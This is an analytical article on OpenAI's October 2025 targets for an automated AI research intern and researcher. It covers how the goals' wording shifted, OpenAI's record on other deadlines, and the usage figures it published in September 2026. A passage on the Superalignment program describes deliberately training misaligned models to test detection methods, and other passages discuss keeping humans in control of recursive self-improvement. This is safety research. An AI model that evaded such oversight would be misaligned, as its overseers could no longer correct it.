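# OpenAI's September 2026 research-intern deadline and the credibility of its March 2028 target

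## What OpenAI forecast in October 2025

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced two goals for the company's own research: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI met the first goal and announced this on 6 September 2026. The second date is still more than a year away. How much the first success should raise confidence in the second goal depends partly on what Altman and Pachocki originally claimed, and the claims they made over two days differed considerably in strength.

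### Why a laboratory wants AI to do AI research

The intern and the researcher are both agents. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps instead of just answering a question, using tools such as a code editor and a computer cluster. To test whether a change to a training method helps, an agent will write the code, run training with and without the change, read the logs, fix any crashes and compare the results. A person can step in along the way. In practice, people run several agents at once. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the system of September 2026 as a layer of agents around human researchers, who decide what needs doing and assign the agents bounded pieces of the work.

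AI research suits agents because most of it happens on computers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the post that announced the intern, describes how researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and add what works to a main training run. A problem at any step can delay the whole process, so an agent that doubles the speed of coding does not double the speed of research.

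If agents could take over most of these steps, the result would be recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how much each generation of systems adds and on what remains scarce, above all computing power. Every laboratory has a reason to hurry because many researchers, according to The Information, think the first to achieve RSI will reach "takeoff", meaning that its research would accelerate so much that others could hardly catch up.

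OpenAI gives other reasons in its September 2026 post, arguing that automated research would make advanced AI cheaper and that an automated researcher could also work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. In the same post, OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. People at other AI companies share this worry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted a 2026 statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control its pace.

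### The livestream of 28 October 2025

On 28 October OpenAI completed a restructuring that left a nonprofit foundation in control of a for-profit public benefit corporation. The same day OpenAI (2025) broadcast a livestream of about an hour, in which Altman and Pachocki explained the new structure, the company's spending on data centers and, unusually, its internal research goals. (They also made other promises, some with dates, on matters as far apart as scientific discoveries and adult content in ChatGPT.)

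Pachocki gave the dates first, along with some reasoning. He argued that a good way to gauge progress is the time horizon of AI models, meaning how long the tasks they can do would take a person. He put it at about five hours and pointed to models that match the best human contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition. People who measure time horizons usually fix a success rate, most often 50%, but Pachocki didn't mention one. A contest with clean problems and automatic scoring also probably makes the models look more capable than they are. He expected the horizon to keep growing rapidly through better algorithms and "test-time compute", the computing power a model uses to think about a problem. He said it would be reasonable to use entire data centers for problems that really matter.

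He then said OpenAI planned to have research interns by September 2026 and a system that could carry out larger projects by itself by March 2028. Altman repeated both dates a few minutes later. The next day he summarized the plans in a post on X, which Kellogg (2025) reproduced in *Bluesky Thread*. The post added that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models.

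| Statement | September 2026 | March 2028 | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki, livestream | "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" | "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" | "internal goals"; "we absolutely may be quite wrong" |
| Altman, livestream | "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" | "a legitimate AI researcher" | "plausible"; "we may be totally wrong" |
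| Altman, post of 29 October | an automated research intern on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" | "a true automated AI researcher" | "internal goals"; "We may totally fail at this goal" |

The three descriptions of the intern differ, and a system could fit one without fitting the others. Pachocki described the intern by its effect on OpenAI's researchers, Altman described it on the livestream by its level of skill, and Altman's post described it by the amount of hardware. An assistant with an intern's skill might save its supervisors very little time, as is sometimes true of human interns. Hundreds of thousands of GPUs could run one system that uses a lot of computation on a single problem, or a very large number of copies that each do a modest task.

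The last column matters more for judging the forecast. An internal goal is an intention, with no probability attached. "Plausible" is a claim about the world, but a weak one, because a person could fairly use the word for a 20 percent chance or a 60 percent chance. Altman weakened it further by adding that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably".

Other remarks in the same hour were bolder. Pachocki said of the September 2026 goal that "we believe that is actually quite close". Altman later spoke of "a realistic shot" at a very important step forward by that date. He also said OpenAI might need far more data centers than it had already committed to if Pachocki's research program came to fruition, "which we think it will". That phrase implies better than even odds, but for the program as a whole rather than for either date. Together, the remarks suggest that OpenAI was fairly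 confident about the intern but had committed itself to very little about the researcher.

In the question session, a viewer asked when AGI would happen. Pachocki answered that AGI now looked to him like a transition over some years, with no single point that divides before from after. Altman called the term "hugely overloaded" and said it was much more useful to state a goal of having a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means" than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. This is a reasonable argument for giving dates, because a laboratory can observe whether a system is doing its research, while people may never agree on whether it is generally intelligent. But the goal has this advantage only if the researcher is well defined, and on the livestream OpenAI did not define it beyond the phrases in the table.

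### Targets, forecasts and what makes a forecast checkable

A target is a result someone works to bring about, while a forecast is a statement of what will probably happen. OTexts' *1.2 Forecasting, planning and goals*, a section of a standard forecasting textbook, warns that businesses often confuse the two and too often set goals with "no forecasts for whether they are realistic". A sales manager who expects to sell 80 units and sets a target of 100 has made no error of judgment if the team sells 85. If the manager had forecast 100, the same result would count against the forecast. People who set targets, unlike weather forecasters, can also influence the outcome. OpenAI could move staff and chips toward the intern as September 2026 approached.

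OpenAI's October statements were mainly targets, with little forecasting beyond the word "plausible". To check a forecast properly, an outsider needs a probability, a judge, and resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for what counts as the forecast coming true.

Scoring a forecaster requires a stated probability. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the intern goal were met, someone who had given it an 80 percent chance would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and someone who had given it 20 percent would score (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The word "plausible" is compatible with either number, so it cannot be scored. Outsiders would have learned only a little even from a stated probability, because it takes many outcomes to distinguish a forecaster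 whose 70 percent is accurate from one who should have said 60.

Resolution criteria are harder to write than they look. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a 2016 bet about whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish of cultured animal product for less than $100. By the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" were ambiguous, and an arbiter had to step in. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the public forecasting website Metaculus, tries to prevent such disputes by requiring question writers to define terms pedantically, think through edge cases and specify times exactly. It also recommends a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to say definitively if the event happened. Only the site's administrators,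 not the question's writer, decide how it resolves.

The October statements only partly met these standards. They gave two dates and a short description of each system. The dates were precise to within about a month, since "by September" can mean before the month begins or before it ends, and OpenAI announced success in between, on September 6th. The descriptions were too vague for the clairvoyant to judge, because they didn't specify which research tasks the system had to do, how often it had to succeed or how much help it could have. When OpenAI announced success, it defined the intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition answers some of this, but it was not part of the October statements. Altman and Pachocki also didn't give a probability or name a judge, so the decision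 about whether OpenAI had succeeded fell by default to OpenAI itself.

OpenAI could have published a short, checkable forecast, such as a 60 percent chance that by 30 September 2026 one of its systems would complete, without human intervention, at least half of a set of 100 research tasks that had each taken a staff member two to five days, with an outside evaluator marking the results. Its hesitation would have been understandable, because nobody at OpenAI could be sure a year ahead which kinds of work agents would be good at, and a badly chosen test can miss real progress. Altman said he published the goals because the public had an interest in knowing them, and publishing even a vague internal goal is more informative than keeping a precise one secret.

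Whether the goal counts as met can depend on the criteria, though. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, had its own milestone for an automated research intern, which required a system described as "autonomous". After OpenAI's announcement in September 2026, it put the probability of that milestone being met at only 43 percent, largely because it was unclear whether an intern working under human direction fit the wording. OpenAI had reached its own goal, but FutureSearch's milestone was somewhat harder, despite having nearly the same name.

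### How people took the dates at the time

News coverage dropped most of the hedges within hours. TechCrunch's same-day report, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* (Bellan, 2025), replaced "plausible" with "will" in its headline, although the text said more cautiously that OpenAI was "tracking toward" both goals. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* called the dates OpenAI's first official timeline for AI research and described the roadmap as ambitious.

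Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information wrote the next day that Pachocki had made a "very specific prediction" about what OpenAI "expects", though little besides the dates was specific. Her article was headlined "How Realistic is OpenAI’s 2028 Timeline For Automating AI Research Itself?" It described an automated AI researcher as a long-standing holy grail for companies like OpenAI, and as one reason the company had worked so hard on its models' coding. The question in the headline was the right one, because a goal should come with a forecast of whether it will be met, and neither Altman nor Pachocki had said anything stronger about 2028 than "plausible".

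OpenAI had said little about what the intern would be, so readers supplied their own definitions. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* described a consumer product, a ChatGPT that could read a paper and compare it with others, although Pachocki had spoken of speeding up OpenAI's own researchers. The article called the timeline bold and the task difficult, and argued that no AI research intern would be useful until AI was 100 percent accurate. In the same week, Kellogg set Altman's post beside one from a practitioner known as xjdr, who reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already ran most of their experiments. In xjdr's example, the agent was managing 16 runs in parallel and had traced the cause of a crash. Altman and Pachocki had said nothing to rule out either TechRadar's standard of perfect accuracy or an intern much like the agent xjdr already had.

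A few days later, on 3 November, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, wrote that Anthropic was, as far as he knew, the only AI company with official AGI timelines. Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027. Greenblatt thought this was unlikely, and he proposed a timeline of earlier events that would have to happen if Anthropic were right, so that people could change their minds before the date arrived. OpenAI had published no such intermediate steps between its intern and researcher targets.

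## OpenAI's other public deadlines and how they turned out

Altman's loosely worded predictions about what AI would be able to do came true, but OpenAI missed or dropped most of the specific things it had said it would deliver.

### An earlier plan to automate research

The closest precedent is Superalignment, a research program that OpenAI announced on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Its goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which meant working out by July 2027 how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intent. OpenAI planned to automate this research by building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then using vast amounts of computing power to run it on the rest of the problem. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview with one of the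 team's two leaders, stressed that this researcher had to be trustworthy as well as capable.

OpenAI listed three steps toward this goal. The team would first develop a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to grade, using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. It would then use automated searches to check the resulting model for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

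OpenAI defined this goal better in one respect than it later defined the intern, because people outside the company would have helped judge whether it had been met. According to a footnote, solving the problem included convincing "the machine learning and safety community" with evidence and arguments. That standard is still vague, since a community has no agreed way to announce that it is convinced.

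OpenAI also promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, cites a source who said nobody told the team whether this meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

The team never came close to any of these. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that its total compute never came close to 20 percent, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for more GPUs. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after his co-leader Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, left. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten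 months and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

The four-year deadline is still some months away, so OpenAI has not missed it, but the program is better counted as abandoned, especially as OpenAI conceded in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. Nobody had shown that an automated alignment researcher was impossible, and the team had published some early results from experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. The program ended because its leaders left and the company wanted its chips for other things. A dated research goal can fail for such reasons even when the science is good.

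### Predictions about what AI would do

Altman published two sets of dated predictions in 2025. In "Reflections", a January blog post quoted in NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?*, he predicted that the first AI agents might start doing real jobs that year and "materially change the output of companies". In *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June, he treated the arrival of agents as a fact. He also predicted that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.

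The prediction about agents came true, at least in software. By October 2025, practitioners such as xjdr had Codex running most of their experiments, which is fairly close to having a junior colleague. It is harder to say whether agents had materially changed what companies produced by the end of that year, because Altman didn't name a company or a measure. A good example came later, in the summer of 2026, when TechSpot reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model had rewritten low-level code for the company's GPUs, with people leading the work, and that this had helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20 percent.

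The prediction about novel insights came true more clearly. During 2026, AI models, including OpenAI's, solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Altman had made a weaker version of this prediction on OpenAI's October livestream, calling it plausible that the models of 2026 would begin to make "small discoveries", with medium or larger ones by 2028. That was too cautious, if anything, but it shouldn't count as a second success. Almost any novel insight is also at least a small discovery, so the same events made both predictions true.

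These predictions were easy to satisfy. The "first" agents and the "arrival" of a kind of system each require only one good example, from any laboratory. Altman was forecasting the industry's progress, not committing OpenAI to deliver anything in particular. He also said on the livestream that OpenAI expected "huge steps forward in model capability" within six months, and probably sooner. That statement is too vague to score, because someone could call almost any new model a huge step.

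Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a numerical prediction that turned out worse. At the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, in March 2025, he said AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve, so his first deadline was September 2025. If he meant the code that programmers everywhere produce, he was wrong, because people were still writing most of it. In October he said the 90 percent figure was true inside Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. He may have meant that all along, but he didn't limit the claim that way in March. He was right that AI's share of the code would grow, and it grew much faster at Anthropic than at the average employer of programmers.

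### Products, users and money

The firmest date on the October livestream was December, for an "adult mode" OpenAI had been planning that would make ChatGPT more permissive for adults in creative writing and sexual content. When a viewer asked when in December it would come, Altman answered that he didn't know exactly when that month it would ship, "but yes". He had called the research intern only plausible.

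OpenAI did not ship adult mode in December. That month Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told reporters that it would come in the first quarter of 2026, according to the newsletter Platformer. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that in March OpenAI delayed it again and then shelved it indefinitely, after staff, advisers and investors objected. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). On 6 September 2026, the day OpenAI announced its research intern, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date.

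OpenAI clearly missed this deadline, mostly for non-technical reasons. A language model can write erotica without any breakthrough, but OpenAI still had to find a reliable way to check users' ages and decide whether it wanted the product at all. Altman named a launch month before the company had done either.

Unlike the other cases, advertising involved no forecast from Altman. A viewer, noting that ChatGPT might add ads, asked why OpenAI would repeat patterns it had criticized. Altman said he was worried about this too and that people would have to judge OpenAI on its actions. OpenAI launched the ads in early 2026. On 31 August, less than 200 days after launch, it announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and ran in more than 40 countries. People can still reasonably object to the ads. Altman made no forecast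 about Sora, OpenAI's video app, either. He said the company would cancel it if it became "super addictive", but gave no date. OpenAI shut it down in March 2026.

The livestream's infrastructure figures are equally hard to score. Altman put OpenAI's commitments at a little over 30 gigawatts of data centers, costing about $1.4 trillion "over the next many years". Six months later Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*, gave the plan as up to $600 billion on computing power by 2030. OpenAI might have scaled back its plan, or the smaller figure might cover only the first part of it, since "many years" could easily run past 2030. Altman also described an aspiration to build a gigawatt of capacity every week for around $20 billion each, or about $1 trillion a year, but said plainly that OpenAI was not committing to it. That cost per gigawatt is less than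 half what OpenAI's existing commitments implied.

The user target is much easier to check. In November 2024, ChatGPT had about 250 million weekly users and OpenAI was aiming for a billion users over the following year, according to a Financial Times report that PYMNTS summarized in *OpenAI Hopes Apple Partnership Can Mark 1 Billion Users*. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the internal target was a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

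The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* reports that ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 800 million in October, a gain of 50 million a month. Even at that pace, it would not have reached a billion until about February 2026. Growth then halved, and by February it had just passed 900 million.

It's not entirely clear when ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users. The Information reported on 28 July 2026 that it was about to. Three days later OpenAI announced more than a billion active users, but BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) explained that the figure covered all the company's products and that OpenAI didn't say whether it was weekly or monthly. The 31 August post on advertising gave ChatGPT "more than 1 billion weekly active users". So OpenAI was seven or eight months late on a goal it had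 given itself about thirteen months to reach, even though ChatGPT was one of the fastest-growing internet products in history.

OpenAI also missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). In remarks quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*, OpenAI called the report "prime clickbait" and said the company was "firing on all cylinders", but did not dispute any figures.

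### Whether the capability dates did better

| Kind | Statement | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research capability | OpenAI, July 2023: solve the core challenges of superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | Abandoned, May 2024 |
| Research capability | Altman, January 2025: first agents "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Came true in software |
| Research capability | Altman, June 2025: systems that find novel insights | End of 2026 | Came true |
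| Research capability | Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90 percent of code | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry; true at Anthropic, by Amodei's account |
| Product | Altman, October 2025: adult mode | December 2025 | Missed, then shelved |
| Product | OpenAI, from November 2024: a billion weekly ChatGPT users | End of 2025 | Seven to eight months late |
| Finance | OpenAI, July 2023: 20 percent of compute for alignment | July 2027 | Not delivered to the Superalignment team |
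| Finance | OpenAI, October 2025: $1.4 trillion of infrastructure | "many years" | Too early to score |
| Finance | OpenAI, 2026: monthly sales targets | Monthly | Several missed |

Both of Altman's capability predictions came true, while OpenAI missed its dates for adult mode and the user target. A plausible reason is that a laboratory sees its own experimental results months before anyone else. Altman said on the livestream that OpenAI could predict "fairly well" what it would get by combining pieces it had already developed. It has no such early evidence of how many people will sign up for ChatGPT or how investors will react to adult mode.

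But the capability predictions that came true were also the vaguest. One impressive proof is enough to show that AI can find novel insights, whereas the target of a billion weekly users set an exact threshold. The two demanding capability claims, OpenAI's four-year alignment goal and Amodei's 90 percent, went badly. These are too few cases to tell whether AI companies are good at forecasting research or whether loose forecasts of any kind tend to come true.

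These cases are also far from a random sample. They include the closest precedent for the research-intern deadline, two well-known posts by Altman, the checkable statements from a single livestream, some business targets that reached the press, and one prediction by a rival. OpenAI has presumably released many features on schedule without press coverage. The selection of internal targets is probably the most skewed, because the press is more likely to report a missed sales goal than one the company met.

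Four of OpenAI's public statements had a clear date and now have a clear outcome. The two about capability, which predicted agents and novel insights, came true on time, but OpenAI missed its dates for adult mode and the user target. With two hits out of four, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying hit rate runs from about 7 percent to 93 percent, which rules out almost nothing. A forecaster who is right half the time would get both capability predictions right by luck one time in four. Counting Superalignment as a failure lowers the capability score to two out of three. Even these figures overstate how much the data show, because the calculation treats the four statements as independent and equally difficult.

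The intern goal has features of both groups. Like adult mode, it was something OpenAI had to build by a certain month, so another laboratory's success would not have counted. But Altman and Pachocki described it about as loosely as Altman had described the agents of 2025.

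## How the two goals were defined between October 2025 and September 2026

In the little over ten months between the livestream and the announcement of success, OpenAI's leaders described the intern and researcher goals several times, never in quite the same words. If the later wordings were easier to satisfy, meeting the first goal is weaker evidence that OpenAI can meet a research deadline, and the company could relax the second goal in the same way before March 2028.

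### The successive wordings

Pachocki gave the first useful detail about the intern in March 2026. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), he said OpenAI was looking for a system that could be given tasks "that would take a person a few days". The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* summarized the interview, including the plan for 2028. In April, Pachocki discussed both goals on the Unsupervised Learning podcast, in *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). In June, *Built for broad benefit*, a general plan for the company by Altman and Pachocki (2026), restated the 2028 goal but left out the intern. OpenAI described both goals again in its September announcement.

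| Date | Source | Research intern | Automated AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Livestream and Altman's post | Can "meaningfully accelerate our researchers"; "intern-level"; runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs | "autonomously delivering on larger research projects" |
| March 2026 | Pachocki in MIT Technology Review; 2028 plan from The Decoder | Does delegated tasks "that would take a person a few days" | Many agents that independently tackle complex problems in many fields, with "people in charge and setting the goals" |
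| April 2026 | Pachocki on Unsupervised Learning | Works on specific technical ideas that a person supplies | Works mostly autonomously for longer, from less specific instructions |
| 8 June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki | Not mentioned | OpenAI "may" have "a significant fraction" of its research done by AI "in tandem with our own researchers" |
| 6 September 2026 | OpenAI | Does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take "a skilled researcher a few days" | "can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment |

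### The "few days" standard

OpenAI did not write the most important part of its definition, the standard of a few days, to fit what its agents could do in September. Pachocki stated that standard publicly in the March interview, almost six months before OpenAI announced that it had met the goal, and the company kept to it.

The September version measured tasks by a skilled researcher's time instead of just a person's, which made it slightly stricter because a skilled researcher gets more done in three days than most people would. But the word "including" made it looser, since only some of the well-defined tasks had to take a few days. The March version described a system for tasks of that length. An agent that mostly did one-hour tasks and occasionally finished a three-day one would fit the September wording better. Neither version gave a success rate, so an agent that succeeded nine times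 in ten and one that succeeded one time in ten could both arguably qualify.

By March, OpenAI had also watched its agents improve for five months. The Decoder reported Pachocki's remark that AI now got through experiments over a weekend that used to take him a week of coding. Coding is only part of a research task, and he added that he wouldn't yet let a model design a complex system. Still, he could reasonably expect agents to manage tasks of a few days by September. The same standard would have been a more impressive forecast in October 2025, when OpenAI had less evidence that its agents could meet it.

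A few days is short compared with a human internship, which usually lasts about three months and often centers on a single project. The day after the announcement, Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) argued that the definition depended on three qualifiers: the tasks were well defined, a human was steering, and the work lasted days rather than months. The article fairly describes how much less OpenAI required than the word "intern" might suggest.

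But OpenAI also could have used an easier definition and didn't. In July 2026 one of its researchers, Noam Brown, said GPT-5.6 was better at AI research than most human interns, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research*. Altman's original phrase was "intern-level", so the company could have announced success on that basis two months early.

### What else changed about the intern

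The most important difference is the amount of human help. MIT Technology Review described the intern in March as solving specific problems "by itself", and The Decoder called it autonomous. In September the intern worked "under human direction". The earlier phrases came from journalists, and the two descriptions are compatible if "direction" means choosing the task. If it also covers stepping in every hour to correct mistakes, then the September goal was easier than the one people read about in March. OpenAI did not say which it meant, and the same ambiguity led FutureSearch to doubt whether the intern met its own, "autonomous" milestone.

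OpenAI also dropped the requirement that the intern speed up its researchers. Pachocki had made this central in October, but the September definition covers only which tasks the system can do. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but presented this as an impression that many of its staff shared and that was consistent with the data. Dropping the requirement matters because a capable agent may not save its supervisors much time. But acceleration is much harder to measure than whether a task was completed, which is a good reason to leave it out of a definition.

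The missing GPU figure is less important, because hardware is part of a system's cost and a laboratory that gets the same research from fewer chips has done better. In September OpenAI reported its agent use in running time and dollars but not in chips, so outsiders cannot tell whether the intern ever ran at the scale in Altman's post.

Some media outlets also expected a product. The Decoder wrote in March that the intern was "set to ship in September", and TechRadar had earlier imagined a new version of ChatGPT. The September announcement instead described how OpenAI's own researchers used coding agents, and did not identify any one system as the intern. Later that month, at the company's DevDay conference, Altman launched agents for customers that run continuously on their own cloud computers. Constantin reported in *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (2026) that Altman spoke of the intern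 as something OpenAI already had.

This looks more like a misunderstanding by the press than a change by OpenAI. From the beginning, Pachocki had talked about helping "our researchers". On the April podcast, he said he expected the intern to look like "a pretty continual evolution" from Codex, which customers could already use. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have promised a separate product called an intern.

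Altman made the original claim sound stronger once it had come true. According to Constantin, he told the DevDay audience that OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would reach the goal within 12 months. His statements in October 2025 were much more hedged, so someone who heard only the DevDay version would give OpenAI too much credit as a forecaster.

### Pachocki's autonomy criterion

The host of Unsupervised Learning asked Pachocki how he would know that OpenAI had reached its intern goal, and what workflow he would look at. Pachocki didn't name a workflow. He said the intern differed from the researcher mainly in "the span of time that we would have it work mostly autonomously", and also in how specific its instructions had to be.

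On this account, a person might give the intern a specific idea for improving a model or running an evaluation differently, and the intern would carry it out. Pachocki thought OpenAI already had the pieces for this and mostly needed to put them together. He did not expect a system that could act on an instruction as broad as "go solve alignment" yet. He said OpenAI might get there at some point, but "not this year", and didn't say whether that point was March 2028.

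The two measures are closely connected. Pachocki observed later in the conversation that when a problem takes a year to solve, deciding what to do on the first day is open-ended, even if everyone agrees what a solution would look like. An agent working on it has to choose where to start and judge whether its approach is working. An agent that can work alone for much longer therefore probably also needs less detailed instructions. The intern and the researcher are then two points on one scale, which fits Pachocki's expectation of gradual progress from Codex.

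A scale like this is useful only if it has numbers. Pachocki said in April that OpenAI was "not very far" from models that could work autonomously for a couple of days, but he did not say how many days or weeks a system would have to work autonomously to count as a researcher.

How long an AI works autonomously also differs from how long its task would take a person, which is the measure OpenAI used in March and September. In Pachocki's example, the AI took a weekend to do a week of human coding. An agent could also run for a week on something a person would finish in an afternoon. And if a person steps in ten times during a three-day task, the agent may meet the September definition even though it never worked alone for more than a few hours. So OpenAI announced the intern under a different standard from the one Pachocki had offered in April. To apply the April standard in 2028, OpenAI would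 need to publish how long its agents work between interventions.

### The 2028 goal

The wording of the second goal changed more. On the livestream, Pachocki spoke of "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" and of a system that delivers larger projects autonomously. The goal was, if anything, broader in March 2026, when The Decoder reported plans for a system that could work on mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, economics and politics, and Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center".

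By June the goal sounded much more modest. Altman and Pachocki described the automated researcher as a system that can "accelerate and increasingly automate" research while remaining steerable and accountable. They said their "internal belief" was that by March 2028 AI might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research together with the company's staff.

The June version is closer to a forecast than most of what OpenAI said in October, because it is a belief about what will happen. But it is extremely weak. A claim that something "may" happen isn't wrong if it doesn't, and "a significant fraction" has no number, so thousands of small tasks could add up to one without any agent completing a project. OpenAI reported that the total running time of agents in its research organization overtook human working time in the summer of 2026. Running time is a poor measure of research done, since an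 agent can waste hours on a bad idea, but a generous judge could have used it to declare the June version met almost two years early.

In September OpenAI again called the system an automated AI researcher, but one that works "under human supervision". This is awkward to reconcile with Pachocki's April distinction between an intern and "really an autonomous researcher", which rested partly on the intern's need for supervision. He said that a person using an intern to build something bigger would still want to oversee the work and decide which pieces fit together.

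The charitable explanation is that OpenAI added supervision for safety and still expects the system to be able to work alone. Good evidence supports this. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published on the day of the announcement, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the core challenge of automating AI research is doing it in a way that keeps people part of the process, rather than "getting there". He also expected that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, which he would be unlikely to write if he were preparing excuses for a weak system. The idea of human control predates September. Pachocki said in March that people should set the goals, and the June plan rejected "entirely automating everything" as unfulfilling and dangerous.

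The less charitable explanation is that OpenAI has given itself room to announce success with a system that still needs people. Both explanations could be true, since a company may add supervision for good reasons and still benefit from the easier target. Unless OpenAI publishes what its supervisors do, outsiders can't easily tell whether they are approving an agent's sound plans or correcting its bad ones.

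OpenAI mostly made a vague intern goal more precise. The task length was public well in advance, and the October goal was just as loose on the two vaguest points of the September definition, the meaning of "human direction" and the lack of a success rate. The wording of the researcher goal has become easier to satisfy. OpenAI has not withdrawn its October description of the researcher, but it may not use that description in March 2028.

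The October wording would also be the hardest to declare met without justification, because people can check whether a larger research project has been delivered. The March version is more ambitious because it covers so many fields, but "tackling" a problem does not require solving it. Under the October wording, OpenAI would still need to say how large the project must be and what "autonomously" allows. It could, for example, choose in advance several projects that would each take a skilled researcher three months, and let its staff pause or stop the agents for safety but not correct their work.

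## The evidence OpenAI published in September 2026

In its 6 September post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, OpenAI wrote that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". Most of the post describes those measurements, which cover how much its research staff use agents, how long the agents run, how much code and how many experiments the staff produce, and how often agents succeed at the tasks people give them. Nearly all of these measure activity. The success rate comes much closer to the definition of an intern, but the longest tasks for which OpenAI stated a result would take a person four to eight hours, while the definition includes tasks of a few days.

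In an appendix on methods, OpenAI defines "researcher" as any member of the research organization, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or support the work in other ways. The median researcher in these charts is therefore not necessarily a scientist, and some of the tasks that agents completed were presumably repairs to a cluster or a data pipeline. The usage figures cover most but not all agent use, because the staff's tools were changing quickly, so they are probably slight underestimates. OpenAI called its measurement efforts preliminary.

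### Spending and running time

OpenAI valued its researchers' use of agents at API rates, the per-token prices it charges outside customers (a token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes). By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of tokens a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days a year, that is about $150,000 and $1.75 million. To match the median, an outside customer would have to pay roughly a second salary for each researcher.

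The growth was extremely fast. According to Park (2026), in *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치*, a post on a Korean forum for users of the AI software PyTorch, the median was $0 in the first week of January and $601 in mid-August. The first week of January is a low baseline because many people are on holiday. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a paper by OpenAI staff and contractors, used a better baseline and still found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many.

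Spending kept rising after the announcement. Median spending in October was $2,400 a day, four times the August figure, according to OpenAI's 18 November follow-up, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

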